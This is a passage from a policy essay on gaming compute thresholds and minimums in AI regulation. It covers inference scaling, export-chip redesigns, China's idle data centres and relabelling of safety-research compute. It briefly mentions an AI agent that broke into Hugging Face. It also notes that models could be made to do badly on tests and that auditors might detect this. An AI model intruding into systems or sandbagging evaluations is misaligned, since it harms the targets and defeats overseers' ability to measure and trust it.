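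But a developer counts as "large" under the Act only if it meets both tests. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and earned nothing would have only the basic duties, while one with $51 million in revenue over three years would have the heavier duties. Under Anthropic's framework either test is enough, so the laboratory with no revenue would be covered if it spent more than $1 billion a year and crossed the compute trigger.

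Spending is also easier to rearrange than revenue. Suppose a company pays $1.2 billion for work and spreads the expense over four years in its accounts. It would report $300 million a year, well below a $1 billion threshold. The FRONTIER Act prevents this by counting the amount paid or incurred, however the company accounts for it. The act also counts spending by affiliated companies.

The AI Kill Switch Act, another federal bill, measures training compute in dollars. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover systems whose training would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If renting one of the chips in the earlier example costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price halves, it buys twice as many, so the number of operations needed to reach the threshold rises as computing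 gets cheaper. This keeps the threshold closer to the most expensive current models, but a model can fall out of coverage without becoming less dangerous.

An operator must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year, and the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That agent used an unreleased OpenAI model, which had therefore earned nothing from customers.

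## How far can AI capability rise without more counted compute?

A count of training operations excludes anything that makes a model more capable after training, much as the naval treaties excluded fuel from a ship's counted weight. It also doesn't measure how well the developer used those operations, so two models with the same total can differ a good deal in capability.

Better algorithms help a model learn more from each operation, so a given ability takes less compute to reach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to rules based on compute. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations today and half as many each year after that, a rate invented for illustration. After two years, a new model could have the ability with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American thresholds. After five years, a new model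 could have it with about 6 × 10^24, which is also below the European threshold.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one's outputs, can also keep counted compute low. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that distillation can give a deployed model abilities that first arose in another model's training run.

Other improvements come later still and don't depend on advances in the underlying model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these *non-model gains*. Goemans and most of the co-authors work at Google DeepMind, and the others at the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper distinguishes three kinds. *Inference gain* comes from using more computation to run the model. *Systems gain* comes from what people build around it, such as tools, software that lets several copies work together, or fine-tuning for a narrow use.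 *Asset gain* comes from things the developer doesn't have, such as a government's classified data.

| Source of capability | How it helps | Effect on the model's training count |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | each operation teaches the model more | lower for the same ability |
| Learning from a stronger model | the new model imitates good answers | lower, and may leave out the teacher's training |
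| Inference gain | the model works longer on each task | none |
| Systems gain | the model can use tools, check its work or divide it up | little or none |
| Asset gain | the model can use restricted data or equipment | usually none |

Goemans and colleagues take their estimates of these gains from other people's studies. In one, a 4-billion-parameter model performed about as well as larger reasoning models, including a version of OpenAI's o3-mini, by combining many of its own attempts at a problem. A 2023 study found that specialised data could improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. These are striking results on particular tests, so they show that such gains are possible, not that they are typical.

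Most software built around a model adds little to its capability. But Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Once people know a method like this, they can share it freely, even if the company keeps its model private.

One objection is that the underlying model still limits what these methods can achieve. Many of the best demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this but reply that weaker models are improving too, so more people can reach a dangerous level of ability even if the best results still require the best models. This matters for a fixed trigger because it has to catch every model above some level of danger, including those well behind the frontier.

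### What more running time buys

A model can use extra computation on one long attempt, in which it plans, checks its work and fixes mistakes, or on many separate attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 per cent with 10 attempts and 99 per cent with 44. Repeated attempts are useful only if a person or program can tell which one worked.

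In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran models with different limits on how many tokens they could use. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 per cent. About 8 per cent of narrow cybersecurity tasks were solved only when models could use 10 million tokens or more. One simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. But on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see if it fails.

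Newer models also get more out of the extra tokens. AISI measured cybersecurity tasks by how long they take a human, and estimated the longest tasks that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to about 14.

In a separate experiment, AISI tested seven models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8. Increasing the tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59 per cent. The choice of model therefore mattered much more than a tenfold increase in tokens. This doesn't prove that training compute mattered more, because the later model may also have had better algorithms and training for long tasks.

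### Could a small model perform like a large one?

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has made the best-known case that inference compute weakens thresholds based on training compute. He makes one argument about models already in use and another about training new ones.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) sets out the argument about models in use with a rule of thumb, in which each quantity is a number of orders of magnitude:

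effective compute = training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference compute

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's trigger, and then run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. That is an increase of four orders of magnitude, so the formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations, which is above every trigger now in law.

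A company with millions of customers could not afford to run every task this way, but somebody who wants a handful of dangerous answers could. Using a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations per token. Even a task that used 100 million tokens would need only 1.4 × 10^19 operations. Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 450,000 times as many.

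However, inference methods often reach a plateau where more computation doesn't help. Ord acknowledged this from the start but pointed out that developers were increasing the amount of compute that could be used before reaching it. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

Ord's February essay said that inference scaling threatened to break the training-compute threshold approach. By October, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) said more cautiously that inference scaling complicates these thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean giving them up. Large models benefit from inference compute too, so the most capable models will probably still be ones that took a lot of compute to train.

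### Training a model on its own best work

Ord's argument about training starts from AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its network suggested moves from the board position, roughly as a human player does by intuition. A search procedure then ran the network thousands of times to explore possible replies, which made the program play much better but required much more compute for each move.

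The developers let two copies of the network, each with the search, play 25,000 games against each other. They then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen. The improved network also made the search stronger, so they could repeat the process. After 40 days, the program with search had a rating of 5,185, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best humans. Without search, the network reached 3,055, about the level of a human professional. The network had gained much of the ability that had previously required compute-heavy search.

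Developers might do something similar with language models. They would run a model for a long time to get good answers, train a new model to produce those answers directly, and repeat. The final model would need little inference compute and could be much better than the original.

This wouldn't necessarily escape a training count. Ord notes that the EU counts inference during training, so the process would raise a model's total and could take it over the threshold. However, the extra duties begin only when a company puts the model on the European market, and the company could use a much stronger model internally before then. Ord also cautions that the method might soon stop producing gains for language models, and by October 2025 he had not seen a company use it successfully on them.

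### How much training can inference replace?

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests both of Ord's arguments against public data. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it alone during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has an interest in showing that thresholds work because it has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. The analysis doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views.

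He took test scores and token counts from the company Artificial Analysis and matched the models to estimates of training compute from Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scores came from four tests, which covered science, mathematics, general academic knowledge and reasoning about long documents. For each test, he grouped the results into eight bands by number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band. He then repeated this for models with different amounts of training compute and for models from different half-years.

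In every half-year he examined, scores rose with more tokens, but by less and less, and eventually stopped rising. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token budget. Both findings count against the idea that running a small model for long enough could make up for any lack of training.

Ruiloba Portilla estimates that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, but his accompanying example implies about 1.2. To score 0.70 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a model trained with 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, 14.4 times the 111,300 needed by a model trained with 10^25. An increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude would be a factor of 25. He may have mistaken a factor of 14 for 1.4 orders of magnitude, or calculated from something other than the rounded numbers in the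 text.

The correction makes inference a slightly better substitute for training but doesn't change the overall conclusion. Ord's rule of thumb also implies 1.4 orders of magnitude (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). An older estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson, which Ruiloba Portilla cites, is one to two orders of magnitude.

A bigger uncertainty is that tokens are only a rough measure of compute. When developers increase training compute tenfold most efficiently, they make the model about 3.2 times as large and train it on 3.2 times as much data, so the smaller model needs about a third as many operations per token. If the models in the example followed this pattern, the smaller one used 14.4 times as many tokens but only about 4.5 times as many operations, or 0.7 orders of magnitude more. Many developers don't follow the pattern, so these figures are an illustration rather than a better estimate.

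How well inference compute replaces training compute also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher on every test. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens as the smaller model did, but the smaller model gained more on another test, tau2-bench. This suggests that inference replaces training less well on harder tasks, though each line in the comparison is based on only two settings of one model.

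The evidence on Ord's argument about training is indirect. Ruiloba Portilla calculates that the cost of reaching a given score on a general index of AI ability has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give 27 or 32,000. If models cost less to run, it would be easier to generate large amounts of good training data with them. But we can't tell from public data whether any company is repeatedly training models on the models' own best outputs.

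### Limits of the benchmark data

Few public results are available for any given combination of training compute, tokens and release date. Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, and Ruiloba Portilla says the errors in the estimates are large enough to affect the exchange rate. His tests are also weighted towards science and other subjects with checkable answers. They cover only single attempts, so they don't show what somebody could achieve by making many attempts and keeping the best.

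Scores can also plateau because a test is too easy. A model that already answers 95 per cent of the questions correctly can gain only 5 more points, however much it improves. Harder tasks leave more room, which may be one reason why AISI saw no plateau in its simulated network attacks even at 100 million tokens.

AISI's results are nevertheless compatible with diminishing returns. It found that performance rose by a similar amount each time the token budget grew by the same factor. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brings a similar gain to going from 1 million to 10 million, but takes 90 million more tokens instead of 9 million. Performance keeps rising, but each extra token adds less to it, so a threat would depend on how fast tokens get cheaper.

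Researchers also disagree about how much recent progress came from inference. Ord's essay *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* looks at models trained to reason at length. On a mathematics test, this training raised scores by 6 percentage points when the models' answers stayed the same length, and by another 28 when they wrote up to 30 times as much. Ord therefore attributes 82 per cent of the improvement to inference.

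Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* counts an increase in inference compute as inference scaling only if the model spends a larger fraction of what a person would cost for the same job. A model that spends $1 on a job a person would do for $100, and later $100 on a job worth $10,000, spends 1% of the human cost both times and uses more compute only because the second job is larger. The distinction affects which models are a concern under a training-compute threshold. If most of the capability gain comes from running models for longer, people could improve older models below the threshold the same way, provided those models can use the extra time. If most of it comes from better models, the older ones stay behind.

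### Could a rule count inference as well?

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order of 2023 and Britain's emerging code of practice, and finds that none attaches a duty to the amount of inference compute. Regulators could add inference to the compute total, but Forethought's essay observes that such a rule would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A developer finishes training before release, while customers choose how long to run the model afterwards.

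Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 operations for models whose training enables them to benefit from a lot of inference compute. This would cover more of the small models that can reason for a long time, but a regulator would have to decide which kinds of training qualify.

Regulators can also take inference into account after a model has crossed the trigger. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice already expects developers to consider inference when they assess risks. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, proposes that developers declare the largest amount of reasoning a customer can request, and that they test the model for dangerous abilities at that level. Without such a rule, a developer could test with a small reasoning budget and truthfully report a low score. The proposal works less well for a model that anyone can download, because its developer doesn't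 control the computers that run it.

These tests help only if someone examines the model. Caparelli Piochi cites DeepSeek-R1, which matched the performance OpenAI had reported for its o1 model and took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train. That is about a third of the EU's threshold, so the compute count alone wouldn't identify the model.

### Why GPT-5 probably took less training than GPT-4.5

A developer may reduce training compute for reasons unrelated to regulation. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably did this with GPT-5, although each earlier model in the series had used more compute than its predecessor. This is an estimate because OpenAI has not published the totals.

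The main reason was that in 2024 developers found ways to train models to reason that made the later stages of training much more productive. Until then, they had usually put about 100 times as much compute into pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, as into those later stages. Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to improve afterwards. With the new methods, developers could achieve similar performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on the later stages.

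OpenAI used the new methods to improve a smaller model as far as it could in the time available. It could have applied them to a larger model, but that would have required more experiments and data. It was under pressure to release something soon, partly because Anthropic's models had been better at programming. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who thinks OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's weakness at programming as a disaster.

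A legal threshold set between the two models' compute totals would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5, which is more capable on many useful tasks, even though OpenAI had good commercial reasons for every choice.

Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 covers only the final training runs. It thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, once experiments are included. It estimates that OpenAI's yearly spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected that OpenAI's next flagship model would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

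### Chips designed for an export limit

Companies have designed AI chips to fit a threshold. In October 2022 the U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced chips to China. BIS said in the rule that China was using advanced computing systems to modernise its military (Federal Register, 2022).

The rule identified restricted chips by their performance and their interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia designed its chips for China around the limit on interconnect speed, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Export Compliance Daily identifies these chips as the A800 and H800 and says Nvidia developed them to comply with the controls. The chips could still do much of the work that the rule was meant to restrict, and nobody had to misreport anything.

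In October 2023 BIS stopped using interconnect bandwidth to identify restricted chips. A chip now needed a licence if its *total processing performance*, a measure of how many operations it can do per second, was 4,800 or more. It also needed one if its performance was at least 1,600 and it had a high *performance density*, which is performance relative to the chip's area.

BIS added the density test because a buyer could otherwise combine several smaller chips. Three chips with a performance of 2,000 each total 6,000, though none reaches the 4,800 limit. Under the density test, each chip would need a licence if its area were small enough for that performance. A manufacturer could spread the same performance over a larger chip, but that would use more silicon and cost more. BIS also required exporters to notify it about certain chips just below the limits, which let it see what companies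 were designing next.

Changing the test from "both" to "either" meant that designers could no longer escape the restriction by lowering only one measure. The old test applied only to chips that were high on both measures, so a designer could lower whichever one mattered less to customers. A minimum target for both tonnes and pieces doesn't leave this option, because the producer has to meet both. The either-or test also restricted more products. CSET notes that it covered powerful gaming chips and weaker data-centre chips, which developers don't need for training frontier models.

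Nvidia then made another chip for China, the H20, according to *The October 2023 Reload* in the online book The Fab. It describes how the American government responded to each workaround with new rules.

In January 2026 the government loosened its policy and began considering applications to export certain chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them (BIS 2026). A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000, more than four times the 2023 threshold, and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can move data to and from its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The 2023 criteria did not include memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify.

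Exporters still need a licence for these chips and must meet several conditions. For example, an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains. BIS still presumes it will refuse applications to send the same chips to China from other countries.

### Has anyone designed a training run to stay below a trigger?

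The evidence about chips doesn't apply to training runs. Ansari lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, that a developer could reach frontier capabilities while staying below a compute threshold. They include fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and relying on more inference. These methods make avoidance possible, but the list doesn't include any developer shown to have used them for that purpose. GPT-5 isn't an example either, since Epoch AI attributes its smaller training run to competition and lack of time. DeepSeek-R1's total compute was well below the EU's threshold, but we can't infer from a low total why a developer chose it.

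Chip makers have also had a stronger incentive than AI developers to stay under the thresholds. Nvidia could lose its sales in a large market if a chip exceeds the export limit, while most laws with training-compute thresholds require reports, tests and precautions but still allow the developer to release the model.

Avoidance would also be harder to spot in a training run than in a chip made for China, whose specifications anyone can compare with the original's. With a closed model, outsiders usually have only an estimate of the training compute. If an estimate of 9 × 10^24 operations could be wrong by a factor of two, the true total might be anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU's trigger. Internal plans that mentioned the trigger would be much better evidence of avoidance, as would a run that stopped just short of it for no technical or commercial reason.

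## Could required minimums of compute or data be met on paper?

Training triggers and export limits give companies a reason to keep a number low. Other AI policies set minimums, such as for a country's computing capacity, the share of a company's compute that goes to safety research, or the number of questions in a safety test. Like the bolt factory's director, whoever has to meet such a minimum can look for the cheapest thing that counts toward it.

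### Computing capacity in China

China's national and local governments plan and report computing capacity in operations per second. One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, or about 2 million ordinary laptops, according to a glossary on the Beijing city government's website. A national action plan (translated by CSET) set a target of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with 35 per cent of it suited to AI. Cities also use these figures to promote themselves. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, has passed 125 EFLOPS, according to Lian (2026), and now aims to become the computing valley of the world.

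China's national totals have grown fast. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) gives 246 EFLOPS for all computing in June 2024. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives that figure for AI computing alone by the end of June 2026, and 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) gives 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September.

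These totals may not be comparable. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives 788 EFLOPS for June 2025 at FP16, a precision that uses 16 bits per number. AI chips usually do at least twice as many operations a second on 16-bit numbers as on 32-bit ones, so the same machines have a larger total at FP16. An authority that sets a target in EFLOPS without specifying the precision lets whoever reports the figure choose it.

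An EFLOPS figure also measures a centre's top speed, not how much computing it does. A centre that ran at 1 EFLOPS all year would perform about 3.2 × 10^25 operations, three times the EU's trigger for a single model. If it averaged a fifth of that speed, it would perform about 6 × 10^24. If it had no customers, it would perform none, but the province could still report 1 EFLOPS.

The unit doesn't measure how the chips are connected. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, wrote in November 2025 that training a large model from scratch takes a single cluster of about 10,000 chips with at least 1 EFLOPS. Centres a tenth of that size are enough for adapting or running models. Ten such centres in ten cities add up to 1 EFLOPS, but nobody could use them as one large cluster without very fast links. The national plan recognised this problem, since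 it also set targets for network delays and fibre connections.

Liang (2026) reports in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* that incompatible software is one reason weaker chips are underused. World Journal cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that servers with Huawei's 910B and 910C chips produce between a sixth and a third as many tokens a day as servers with Nvidia's H800. A count in EFLOPS would capture any part of that gap due to lower rated speed, but not the rest, which would come from factors such as memory and software.

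### How much of the capacity stands idle?

The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* explains why provinces built so many data centres. Under a national programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing, western provinces with cheap electricity were to do computing work for the crowded east. Local officials saw data centres as a way to attract investment and improve their own standing, so they offered subsidies, tax benefits and cheap rent. Beijing had not selected Shaanxi for the programme, but the province built 22 large centres in the hope of joining later. Some western centres lacked the fibre to move large amounts of data quickly, and they struggled to find skilled staff and local customers.

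AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), which summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review, attributes the empty buildings partly to speculation by private investors. TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* describes a plan to sell spare capacity at centres that local governments had backed.

Estimates of how much capacity people use vary widely.

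| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The Star | October 2024 | under 5% use of the central processors in privately held servers |
| AIwire, citing Chinese news outlets | March 2025 | up to 80% of newly built computing resources unused |
| TechRadar | July 2025 | many centres at 20–30% of capacity |
| The Strategist | after November 2025 | some western centres at 20–30%, against a goal of over 60% |
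| Xinhua, citing the industry ministry | June 2026 | 71.4% for facilities nationwide |

The last figure doesn't necessarily contradict the others. The low figures mostly describe new, western or privately held machines, while the ministry's figure covers the whole country a year or more later, after demand for AI had risen. The ministry may also mean something different by utilisation, which Xinhua doesn't define. The Beijing glossary defines a data centre's utilisation as the share of its racks that are in use, and a rack can be in use while its processors are almost idle.

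Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* reports a proposal from Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, to measure three rates separately. Suppose a centre has room for 1,000 processors, and its operator has installed 800 and rented out 600, of which 200 on average are doing useful work. The centre has a rack-up rate of 80 per cent, an allocation rate of 60 per cent and an effective utilisation rate of 20 per cent. Zheng thinks the effective utilisation rate is the one that should count.

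Meanwhile, Chinese AI companies have run short of compute. According to Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026), Zhipu AI cut sales of its coding subscription to a fifth of their previous level in January 2026, and Moonshot AI repeatedly restricted access to its Kimi model. Zheng said in November that surplus and shortage existed at the same time. Training needs large clusters and customers need capacity at busy hours, but the idle machines may be too small, too far away or free only at night.

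Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, reject the idea that China's data centres are simply empty. They accept that many were overbuilt and that vacancy is high, but say new AI centres are filling remarkably fast. They estimate that the more than 1,000 facilities they track have over 24 gigawatts of capacity, more than Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined. Their company sells the underlying database, so it gains if readers find the usual estimates unreliable. Still, an outsider can check a claim about a named building more easily than a national average.

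This is the closest thing in AI to the Soviet tonnage plans. The idle centres are well documented, but it's less clear how far the targets caused them. Provinces also wanted investment and growth, private firms were speculating, and American export controls limited which chips anyone could buy. Substitution explains the local governments' idle centres better than the private ones, because an official may already have received credit for building a centre that sits idle, while a private owner loses money on it. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found that use varied widely and singled out centres led by local governments and state-owned platforms as needing to deliver more value.

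The central government has since added other tests. Malay Mail (2025) reports that the state planning agency began to require a purchase agreement and a minimum rate of utilisation for new projects, and banned local governments from taking part in small projects. The Strategist adds that Beijing wants every centre to reach at least 60 per cent utilisation, and wants no new large centres built in cities where existing ones are below 50 per cent.

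A purchase agreement is a better test than a minimum rate, because the customer would rather not pay for useless capacity. It would be a weaker test if the customer belonged to the same local government as the centre. How well a minimum rate works depends on its definition. If it counts racks in use, an operator can raise it by filling empty racks with old servers.

Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* describes the government's other remedy, a network that would link data centres and sell their surplus computing power. By the end of 2025, a national platform could schedule work on 110 EFLOPS, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That is about 7 per cent of the 1,590 EFLOPS of AI computing given in the same report, if both figures are measured the same way.

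### OpenAI's promise of 20 per cent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years.

The words "secured up to then" matter in a fast-growing industry. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute when it makes such a promise and 1,000 units four years later. It can keep its promise with 20 units, which by then is 2 per cent of its compute, but readers who remember only "20 per cent" will expect 200 units.

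OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI broke a promise, but this wasn't substitution, because OpenAI did not claim to have met the 20 per cent by counting other work. But nobody outside the company could check how much compute the team had received, and OpenAI had not published a definition of what would count. A company that wanted to avoid the cost of a legal minimum would start by looking for a definition that let it count other work.

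### A legal minimum for safety research

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed such minimums in August 2026. The group, which forecasts AI progress, wants the US government to be able to slow the development of more capable models. One option would require leading companies to use at least 70 per cent of their compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for making models more capable. The group says the percentages are examples and its ideas are tentative.

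The rule might change less than its percentages suggest. For example, a hypothetical company uses 55 per cent of its compute to serve customers, 15 per cent for work that would already qualify as safety research and 30 per cent to make its models more capable. The 25 per cent minimum for safety research would add only 10 percentage points. If the company could relabel 8 points of its capability research as safety research, the rule would add only 2 points of actual safety research.

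| Use of compute | Before the rule | Rule met honestly | Rule met with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | 55 | 70 | 70 |
| Safety work that already qualified | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| New safety work | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Capability work reported as safety | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Other capability work | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Total reported as safety | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| Total actually spent on capability | 30 | 5 | 13 |

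The auditor sees 25 points of safety research in each of the last two columns. Even with relabelling, the company has cut its capability work by more than half, mainly because of the minimum for customers. So the rule would still slow the company down, but would do little for safety research.

Relabelling is hard to prevent because much of the research serves both purposes. For example, a method that finds errors in a model's reasoning can catch deception and also improve the model's answers in mathematics. AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture, and points out that the company knows far more about its own work than a regulator does. Casper and colleagues had the same difficulty with their exemption for safety work, although in their case the label would lower the count rather than raise it.

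### Can publication stop relabelling?

AI Futures Project proposes requiring the company to publish the results of everything it runs on the safety compute, and by default the code as well, so that no one has to judge what the research is for. If the company used that compute to make its models more capable, it would bear the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

Suppose an experiment costs a company $10 million in compute and would be worth $30 million if the company kept the result secret, but only $4 million if competitors could read it. The company won't run the experiment if it has to publish the result.

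That reasoning is less convincing once the minimum is in force, because the company has to spend the compute on something. If a safety experiment of the same size would be worth $1 million to the company, the published capability experiment, worth $4 million, is still the better choice. Publication removes most of the gain from relabelling, but doesn't by itself give the company a reason to do useful safety research.

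The company could also meet the minimum with filler. Good safety research needs experienced people as well as chips, but only the chips count toward the minimum. A company short of researchers could run an old safety test a million times with slightly different wording and publish every result. This would use up compute just as making heavy bolts uses up steel. Outside researchers would probably notice, but under the simplest version of the rule an auditor checks only whether the company has published the work.

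Requiring researchers to publish all their code could also hinder honest work, because the most relevant experiments use the company's newest models and methods, which it doesn't want competitors to see. The company might make researchers work with older systems instead, and their findings might not apply to the new ones.

AI Futures Project therefore suggests letting companies withhold code that would reveal their models' design, and letting researchers ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability gains were disclosed. The minimum would start at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability, and rise to perhaps 25 per cent once the rules worked. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to independent safety organisations, which have less reason to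 relabel their work.

The group assumes that the two kinds of research would still overlap with publication. In modelling its rule's effect, it assumed that the 25 per cent for safety would also advance capability as much as another 5 per cent of direct work would. Half of the remaining progress from a company's research compute would then be a by-product of safety research.

A company could get around the 70 per cent minimum by selling computing time to an outside firm, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. The sale would count as serving a customer, even though the computing would serve the same purpose as internal research. AI Futures Project would make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Auditors would check compliance, and whistleblowers might report violations.

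### Auditors instead of publication

The alternative is to let companies keep the research private and have auditors verify that the compute went to safety research. The auditors would also estimate how much each company would gain by using any of the findings to improve its main models, and the government would adjust the minimum based on those estimates. AI Futures Project considers this a competitive option, though its best guess is that publication would work better.

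Private work might be more useful because it could use the company's newest systems, but somebody would have to decide what each project was for. Two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether an experiment with a new training method is mainly safety research. Their judgments would be harder to check than an auditor's measurement in Gujarat, which an engineer could repeat.

A reader who commented on AI Futures Project's proposal raised a more basic problem, which is that a company could cooperate with an audit while the findings were harmless and withdraw when the audit threatened to delay its training. Anthropic is the only company known to have given outsiders the access of an employee, and it gave that access to the evaluation organisation METR voluntarily. Another reader compared this with banking, where the law gives examiners access that a bank can't really refuse. An auditor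 of AI research would need similar powers.

AI Futures Project would also measure whether models were improving more slowly, and change the minimums if they weren't. Companies could make their models do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could detect this, for example by training a model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears.

It would prefer a limit on the risk each company creates, as judged by several independent assessors, to a share of compute, because the risk matters rather than the speed of progress. But risk estimates are subjective, and a hostile government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A share of compute is harder to abuse because it is easier to verify.

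IFP, an American think tank, also wants compute to move towards customers and safety research if automated AI research becomes too dangerous. It would first specify which research activities are dangerous and set thresholds for them. A company above a threshold would have an incentive to move resources elsewhere. This approach would depend mainly on how dangerous research is defined, and a company would gain by describing its work as something else.

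No law requires either share, so there are no documented cases of companies gaming them. The closest evidence is about other counts.

### Test questions in China's AI standard

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the country's current standard for chatbots and similar services, sets several kinds of numerical minimums. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 types of risk, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and inciting people to overthrow the socialist system. Providers prepare a library of keywords for finding forbidden content and several banks of questions for testing their models.

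Each bank has a minimum size, and most types of risk have their own minimum. For example, at least 50 questions must cover each of the 17 risks in the first two groups, and at least 20 must cover each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions, and the provider can choose the subjects of the rest.

| What the provider prepares | Minimum size | Needed to cover the listed subjects | Free choice |
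|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 10,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Questions to test the model's content | 2,000 | 1,130 | 870 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 340 | 160 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 260 | 240 |

These numbers have less legal force than they appear to. The standard is recommended, not mandatory, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, which sells compliance services. The minimum sizes are in an appendix marked "for reference". In an earlier version, translated by CSET, the keyword library and question banks were in the main text. Even so, the standard says it supports the registration of AI services, so a provider that wants approval has a reason to follow the appendix. Providers had registered 748 services by the end of 2025, according to Global Times.

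A minimum number of questions doesn't determine how difficult they are. A provider could write one question about insulting people from a certain province, replace the name of the province 49 times and have its 50 questions. A model that refused the first would probably refuse the others, so the provider would learn little from the other 49. Questions that a real user might ask, with an innocent excuse or in several steps, take more work to write and are more likely to make the model fail.

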